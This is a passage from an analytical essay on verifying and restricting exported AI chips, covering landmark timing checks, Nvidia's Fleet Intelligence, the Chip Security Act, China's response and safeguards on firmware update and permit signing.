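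Nvidia's virtual-GPU software is closer to AI computing. It lets several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, share one data-centre GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server, run by Nvidia or kept on the customer's premises, and must renew it regularly. Without a licence, the GPU runs at full speed for about 20 minutes. Nvidia's driver then limits the frame rate and slows general calculations, and after a day the limits become severe. They disappear once the virtual machine gets a licence.

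A customer whose subscription lapses therefore loses performance on hardware it owns. But the restriction is in the virtual-GPU software, so the customer can stop using that software and run calculations directly on the same GPU without a licence.

Customers accept these arrangements because they know the terms before they buy and get something in return, such as a lower starting price or extra power for a few days a year. They also have a lot to lose by cheating. A bank that activated mainframe cores without paying would risk being sued and losing IBM's support for the machine that runs its payments. By contrast, a permit scheme for AI chips already sold would take away something the owner had paid for in full.

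### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location verification checks where a chip is without changing its performance. Satellite positioning works badly for this because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and an attacker can imitate them, as Mulligan (2025) explains in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The usual proposal relies on "landmarks", which are internet servers at known physical locations. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key its maker built in, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. Companies already use reply times, without the signature, to check which country their data is in, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

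Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, which gives a simple limit:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

Each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 km between landmark and chip, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is within 500 km. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where the circles around them overlap.

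Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is more than 1,800 km away, so a signal over fibre would take at least 18 milliseconds to get there and back. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in China. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip might be in Hainan or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection.

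Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so the physical limit often leaves a large circle of possible locations. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design outline, therefore borrows a method from *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024). The landmarks first measure the delays between one another, and the operator uses the results to set a maximum distance for each delay that holds for about 95% of the measurements. To check a chip, each landmark sends it around 20 messages and uses the fastest reply. The method tolerates false results from some of the landmarks, so it can still work if an attacker controls a few of them.

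People disagree about whether an owner can make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, argues that attackers can only add delay, which widens the circle and looks suspicious. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that unusually fast connections could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Their warning applies most to calibrated estimates, which assume a typical connection. But even the physical limit assumes that signals travel through glass fibre. Radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds could in principle come from 750 km away. A regulator could allow for this by using the larger radius and placing landmarks closer to the declared sites.

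### What the tests measured

Supporters most often cite a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, it ran on servers from Google's Cloud Run service, which suggests that landmarks could be rented computers. Avellar and Grunewald call the demonstration a "rudimentary version". Neither account gives the number of servers or how accurately they located the chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km), but for the method in general, and the organisation campaigns for the bill of that name.

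Alpay and Alpay (2026) provide better measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs and tested whether a customer with no special access to the machine could check its location. They also tested whether the timings would rule out a set of false locations.

| Rented machine | Landmarks that answered | Result | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
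| Server in Sofia | 30 of 48 | Smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | 9 of 10 |
| Nvidia B200 | 169, one of them discarded as faulty | Within 44 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |

Alpay and Alpay give the Sofia result as 9 of 11, but their list of 11 includes the true site. They needed other evidence about the network to exclude Reykjavik, the one false location that passed. The B200 result was much tighter because a landmark near the machine got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km. The nearest reliable landmark to the V100 gave a radius of 298 km.

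Most of the false locations on the Sofia list were on other continents, which made the test easy. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a system accurate to 270 km could not always tell whether a chip was in Taiwan or mainland China. The design outline calls for extra landmarks there and around the border between the two Koreas. It cites research that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

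The cost estimates are low. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald budget that much for the firmware alone and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. That range matches Transformer's figure of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, so the IAPS estimate presumably leaves out a dedicated network. Spread over a million exported chips, $12.5 million a year is $12.50 per chip per year.

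### Whether the right chip is replying

A fast reply helps locate a chip only if that chip sent it. The maker's key is supposed to guarantee this, but Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access might extract the key. They propose identifying a GPU by small differences in how its hardware behaves, and they re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests.

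Alpay and Alpay did something similar by measuring how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. Their program matched all 358 measurements from two GPUs to the correct GPU. The two were different models, though, and a regulator would need to tell apart thousands of chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that this is possible.

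In the location tests, the landmarks timed replies from the server's network connection, not from the GPU, so the result depends on the two being in the same place. The design outline addresses the same problem. A GPU usually can't run the checking procedure by itself, so the server's main processor has to pass the messages on, but under the outline that processor should not be able to produce the GPU's signature. The outline also requires owners to open their firewalls to the landmarks. A data centre with no internet connection could not take part.

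### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was building a tool that could help locate its chips. It had demonstrated the software privately and planned to estimate location from the delay in communicating with its own servers, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today. In its own announcement, Nvidia presented the tool as a way for data-centre operators to spot overheating, failing parts and power surges. It called the service "opt-in" and said that customers would install the software themselves. The software would be open source and could read data from the GPUs but not change their settings.

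Nvidia released the service free of charge in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The agent on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, covering power, temperature, workload, memory errors and the connections between GPUs. It also checks that drivers and firmware are consistent across the fleet. Once a day, or on request, the GPU signs a report on its firmware, and Nvidia compares the report with the expected values. This attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets only the monitoring.

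Nvidia's release post does not mention timing. Operators can group their machines by site, but an operator-entered site name would prove little to an inspector. Six months later, the company described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, but did not explain how it determines location. Timing is the most likely method, given what Nvidia told Reuters.

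On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It gave no start date or penalty for the requirement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, notes that Bloomberg saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress.

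Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Transformer reported. In *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Gioino (2026) reports that after 11 hours of questions in Congress, Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but maintained that the company hadn't known.

If all 100,000 GPUs were Blackwell chips, worth roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the service would cover about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or around 0.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026, using a rough estimate of 50 million H100-equivalents. The requirement should increase coverage, because a neocloud that wants to buy next year's chips has a strong reason to comply. But a company that no longer needs Nvidia's goodwill can remove the agent, and its chips will run as before.

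### Why inspectors still have to visit

Avellar and Grunewald compared methods that could be in place within about a year for checking exported chips. Their criteria included effectiveness and how much each method intrudes on the chip's owner.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing checks | High | Not invasive | Blind until someone installs and connects the chip |
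| Random requests to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register of chips and their owners |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Expensive, and a dishonest owner can stage the site |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staging, including AI-generated video |
| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers |

Nobody yet uses timing checks or return requests to enforce export rules, so those two ratings are judgments about how the methods would perform. In a return request, BIS would name particular chips and give the owner a day or two to ship them to a place such as the nearest US embassy. This would add little to the chip replacement that data centres already do. In one group of 1,056 GPUs at an American research centre, staff replaced about five a year (0.45%) because of faults.

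A landmark can't query a chip that is switched off, which matters because smuggling usually happens in transit, according to Transformer. A shell company buys the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on before anyone has switched them on. If BIS kept a register of expected installation dates, it could notice a chip that never reported, but it could not tell from the register whether the chip was in China, in a warehouse or in a data centre whose firewall blocked the messages.

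For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald want timing checks to run continuously and prompt a video check or a visit when something looks wrong. They add that verification can only detect a violation, so an investigation and penalties have to follow. BIS would struggle to carry out many visits itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 would fully close the gap. They suggest using accredited private auditors, but no system for this exists yet.

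Visits can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a US server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the men are accused of setting up non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection.

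An inspector who counted boxes and read stickers could have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone on site against a list submitted in advance, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment works. Their strongest suggestion is to have a powered-on chip sign a challenge, which a dummy could not do. A visit can also settle questions that timing checks leave open, such as whether a chip that doesn't respond is broken or missing.

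### Locating a chip does not stop it

The systems described here either bill customers for computing power or help to locate chips. No one has publicly shown a system that disables an AI chip against its owner's will. Nvidia's virtual-GPU software slows a chip only for customers who chose to use it. The company has said that no feature in its GPUs lets it or any remote actor disable them, and Fleet Intelligence only reads data. CAIS Action Fund says that timing checks in general would also leave a chip running normally after someone moved it to another country.

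Some of the people working on location checks want to link them to disabling chips. IAPS treats locking a chip remotely as a possible later step that would depend on new mechanisms in the chip. Mulligan also expects chips that switch themselves off in the wrong place to need more extensive changes to be secure. The design outline goes furthest, proposing that a chip could slow down or stop after failed checks, but only once the location system has been thoroughly tested.

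The testing matters because errors would do far more harm if chips shut themselves down than if they only reported their location. If a daily check wrongly placed one chip in a thousand outside its permitted country, a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. An agency that only received reports could repeat the measurements over several days, as the outline advises, and most of the alarms would probably disappear before anyone sent an inspector. If each chip acted on the first result, 1,000 lawfully owned chips would stop every day, and a single one could interrupt a training run that used thousands of others.

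## Bills and public statements: who would be allowed to restrict a chip

Owners of AI chips can refuse location checks unless a government or a supplier requires them. The main American attempt to require them is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would have the Commerce Department mandate safeguards against smuggling for AI chips sent abroad. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the bill's leading sponsors, is a former physicist who has helped design chips. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The startup restriction resembles offline licensing. The latest version of the bill keeps the tracking but does not tell the department to require a kill switch.

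### From a House bill to the annual defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act in early May 2025. Four Republicans and four Democrats, led by Bill Huizenga of Michigan, introduced the House version (*Chip Security Act*, 2025) on 15 May. Early texts also required the department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took this to include slowing a chip down or fitting a kill switch. A redraft dated 15 July 2025 had a clause about kill switches, and the latest text no longer requires the study.

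Rep. Bill Huizenga tried to attach the bill to that year's defence legislation with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but Congress passed the defence law without it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to his office's *UNANIMOUS*. The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro smuggling charges (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

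Its sponsors then returned to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Huizenga offered a revised text for the House version on 28 June. In July the Senate's draft was due to include the Act and two other bills on chips and chip-making equipment for China, according to a news report that Sen. Banks's office republished in *Tech* (2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 to 206 while the Senate's version was stalled, MeriTalk reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the final bill that day, so the Act was not yet law.

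The requirements became looser over successive versions. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compared the first two versions in this table. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, assumed that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

| Provision | House bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year | One year |
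| Extent of the requirement | Location checks on every covered chip | Checks for diversion, to the "maximum extent practicable" | Checks for diversion, as far as the department itself recommends |
| Reports to BIS of suspected diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Compulsory | Left to the department |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that the department finds appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

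If Congress passed the June text in mid-December 2026, the department's rule would be due in mid-December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be required until December 2030. If sales of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, customers would have bought roughly 125 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. That total includes chips in the United States, which the Act exempts.

### What the latest text would require

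Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". It lists four kinds:

- periodic inspections or stock checks at the chips' approved destination
- periodic statements, by an American company or another that the department trusts, that it can account for all its chips and controls them securely
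- timing checks from trusted landmark servers
- anything else that the department decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so an American cloud company with data centres abroad might comply by certifying that it still controls its chips, without changing any software. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner might know when to prepare for one.

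Under a separate clause, the Act may not be read as directing the department to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would let a chip work only in approved places. The clause means that Congress is not ordering the department to require such mechanisms, but it does not ban the department from requiring them. CAIS Action Fund overstates the clause when it tells critics that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. Another line preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The department must also study "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and it may later require stronger mechanisms.

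A court might still read the clause as a ban, because Congress would have specifically named kill switches. Replacing "direct" with "permit" in that clause would remove most of the doubt.

The Act would mostly miss chips that are already abroad. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. American export law defines such a transfer as a change of user or use. A chip that stays in the same Malaysian data centre with the same owner would need no mechanism. It would need one if the owner sold it to another Malaysian company, but a smuggler would be unlikely to report the sale to the department. The department could also check the location and ownership of chips exported earlier and keep a register of them, but neither power would let it install anything on those chips.

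The required mechanism would also fail to detect Chinese developers who rent chips in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand over the internet. Scott complained of this practice at a hearing on 3 December, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). A timing check would find those chips where they should be. The department would have to study illegal access as well as diversion, but the required mechanism would need to detect only diversion.

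### The arguments over mandatory tracking

Supporters say that a software update would be enough. Nvidia's recent chips can already sign reports about themselves, and the June text does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. IAPS expects a software-only scheme to be cheap. The sponsors also offer the industry an incentive, since the department would have to consider recommending looser export rules for chips with these mechanisms. A buyer in a country with a high risk of smuggling might then find it easier to get an export licence. The day before the committee vote, *Action Alert* (2026), from the national security lobbying group FDD Action, urged members to support the bill as a measure to "detect and prevent" smuggling.

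This argument is strongest for customers who cooperate, such as a cloud company that wants to show its chips are where it said.

Nvidia objected to built-in ways of disabling chips in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that such a mechanism is a permanent weakness, since the owner can't remove it and hackers or hostile governments would look for it. He contrasted it with the remote-wipe feature on a phone, which the owner chooses to use. He also cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip for which the government would have held spare keys. Researchers found flaws in it, buyers didn't want it, and the government abandoned the project within a few years.

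Reber's objection applies directly to Foster's original idea of a chip that won't start without a licence. It is weaker against the current bill, which calls for location checks but does not stop the chip from running. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also reports on chips without restricting them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and other large American chip companies, called the mechanisms "potentially infeasible". This objection is strongest if the law requires reliable evidence from an owner who is trying to cheat. Chip companies don't control the servers their chips end up in or their customers' firewalls, and security features vary between companies' chips. Accuracy also varied widely in the public tests of rented GPUs. But the June text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law, and it allows inspections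 instead of timing checks. The SIA's objection would therefore apply mainly to a strict rule that the department might write later.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that the mechanisms would create new weaknesses. If every exported chip had to contain the same reporting function, attackers would have a single target on millions of machines, some of them in the data centres of American allies. A location service would also collect a valuable list of where the world's AI chips are. The June text partly addresses these risks. The department doesn't have to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and it must give priority to confidentiality and security risks when it considers stronger mechanisms. The July 2025 draft had the same protection without the word "meaningfully", so the newer wording allows some added risk.

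### What Nvidia told Foster and the Senate

According to a summary by Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster the tracking requirements were technically doable, although the industry opposed the bill. The account comes from Foster, a sponsor of the bill who benefits if people believe it, but it is plausible because Nvidia was already offering Fleet Intelligence by then.

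Foster's account weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it does not contradict Reber, who objected to secret access and remote shutdown. Nvidia may also have meant only that it could build the feature. Preventing an owner from falsifying the chip's location is much harder, and nothing in the summary suggests that Nvidia promised this.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Scott at a Senate Banking Committee appearance on 3 December that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had made a similar admission two days earlier, after House members questioned him.

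In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling but had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He committed Nvidia to sharing information and working with the government. He also announced that Nvidia's chief security officer would report directly to him and that the board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. He did not mention the Chip Security Act or say whether Nvidia would accept compulsory tracking. The offer to share information is consistent with the Act's location register, but Huang gave no sign that Nvidia would let the government restrict a chip.

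Lawmakers had reasons to distrust a voluntary arrangement. They were asking about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that news reports had linked to possible diversion, and about Huang's personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Scott asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". A system run by Nvidia alone would depend on the company to report problems with its own customers.

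### China and the H20

China reacted to the idea of remote control before Congress had passed anything. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less capable chip designed to meet American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers to put tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors" that would allow remote control. Reber's post came five days after the summons.

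In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might go to China. The trackers were separate devices hidden in packaging or inside servers, so they are not evidence of a hidden function in the H20, but they made it easier for Beijing to argue that buyers should be suspicious.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, just after Washington began to require a licence for them. It sold about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, although Washington had agreed in July to let sales resume. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects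 that were less than 30% complete.

Fear of a kill switch was only part of the reason. China had wanted for years to replace American chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had angered Chinese officials by saying publicly that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's finance chief blamed the lost orders on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

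Chinese technology companies seem to have been less worried about remote control than their government was. After the United States agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the faster H200, Reuters reported that these companies had ordered more than 2 million. They probably would not have ordered so many if they had expected Washington to shut the chips down. The evidence therefore suggests that the Chinese government moved buyers towards domestic chips, with remote control as one of its stated reasons. There is little sign that buyers outside China switched for that reason.

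Beijing also denounced the 2026 bills as a threat to global supply chains when senators moved to put the Chip Security Act and the two related bills into the defence legislation, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

### Whether the update channel can be protected from misuse

Nvidia can already sign firmware that restricts its GPUs, so part of the power that critics fear exists today. Owners can usually protect themselves by refusing an update or staying offline. A rule that only made chips answer timing checks would leave this protection in place, but offline licensing would remove it.

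A government could misuse the update channel by ordering the vendor to sign an update. In February 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case that March after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether a government can compel a company to sign an update. For AI chips, the US government could rely on export law, which already lets it attach conditions to a licence. The June text also adopts a section of the 2018 export law that exempts most export decisions from the usual court review. A foreign owner whose chips the department had wrongly restricted would have few ways to challenge the decision.

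A vendor could use the update channel for its own commercial benefit. HP described its restrictions on other companies' ink as partly a security measure. A chip company could likewise present a limit on cheaper chips or a competitor's software as compliance with an export rule, and outsiders would struggle to check that claim if the firmware was secret.

Attackers have already misused update channels. In 2019 the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had sent malware through the update tool of the computer maker ASUS, signed with ASUS's genuine certificates. Kaspersky estimated that the malware had reached more than a million computers, but it targeted only about 600, which it identified by their network addresses. An attacker with similar access to a chip maker could single out one country's data centres. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese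 government had broken into telephone companies and reached the systems that the companies maintain for court-approved wiretaps.

A thief with a regulator's permit key could issue permits to smuggled chips, which would defeat the rule, but could not use the key to stop anyone's chip. The firmware key needs stronger protection because a thief could use it both to defeat the rule and to stop chips, provided the thief's update reached them. As far as is publicly known, Nvidia's 2022 breach did not expose its firmware keys.

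### Shared signing

A threshold signature is valid only if at least *k* of the *n* key holders take part, so a thief has to steal *k* keys. The CNAS working paper and Petrie's permit design suggest involving several governments or regulators.

For permits, this protection has a cost. A chip that needs regular permits stops when too few holders agree to sign, and the number of refusals needed to stop it is:

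refusals = n − k + 1

With five key holders, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed on a permit | Refusals that stop the chip | Stolen keys that let a thief issue permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five signatures makes permits very hard to forge but lets any one government shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Requiring only one signature prevents that, but a thief could then forge permits by stealing any of the five keys. If a thief had a 2% chance of getting each key in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of stealing enough keys to forge a permit would be about 10% if one signature were required and about 1 in 13,000 if three were. The difference would be smaller if the holders kept their keys in the same kind of equipment, since one flaw could expose them all.

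With firmware, by contrast, the chip keeps running its current version if the key holders refuse to sign an update, so a high signature threshold protects the owner from unwanted restrictions. It would also delay urgent security fixes. A careful design might therefore require four signatures on firmware and two on permits. It could not leave the vendor as the only firmware signer, because the vendor could then release a version that accepted different permit keys and bypass the other key holders.

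None of this helps if one government has authority over all the holders, because it could send the same secret order to each of them, as the US could with five American companies. The holders would have to be in countries that are unlikely to act together against the owner, and those countries would have to agree on which chips to stop.

### Outside audit

Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is a useful test of outside audit. From 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire examined Huawei's products for British networks. Huawei paid for the centre, and British security officials supervised it. Its oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about the risks, partly because it was difficult to confirm that the source code the examiners had read matched the software running in the equipment. In July 2020 the government ordered operators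 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions had made its future chip supply uncertain. Ten years of inspection had found many faults but had not built enough trust to last when relations between governments changed.

Public logs could solve part of this problem. Since 2021 Google has published fingerprints of its Pixel phones' software in a log that outsiders can check for later changes. If an AI chip accepted only firmware listed in such a log, neither a vendor nor a government could secretly send a special version to one customer, and the chip would reject a thief's version unless it appeared in the log. Outsiders would still need the source code to know what each version did. A log would also not record a refusal to renew a permit, although the owner would soon notice.

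Together, shared signing and a public log would make theft and secret misuse by a vendor much harder. They would do less against a government that restricts chips openly under its own laws, which is the case that worries foreign buyers. Giving the buyer's government a key would be the most convincing protection. If firmware for chips in China needed a Chinese signature, the United States could not restrict them by update without China's consent. But China could then also block any export rule that the United States wanted to enforce through updates, so the United States would have little reason to agree.
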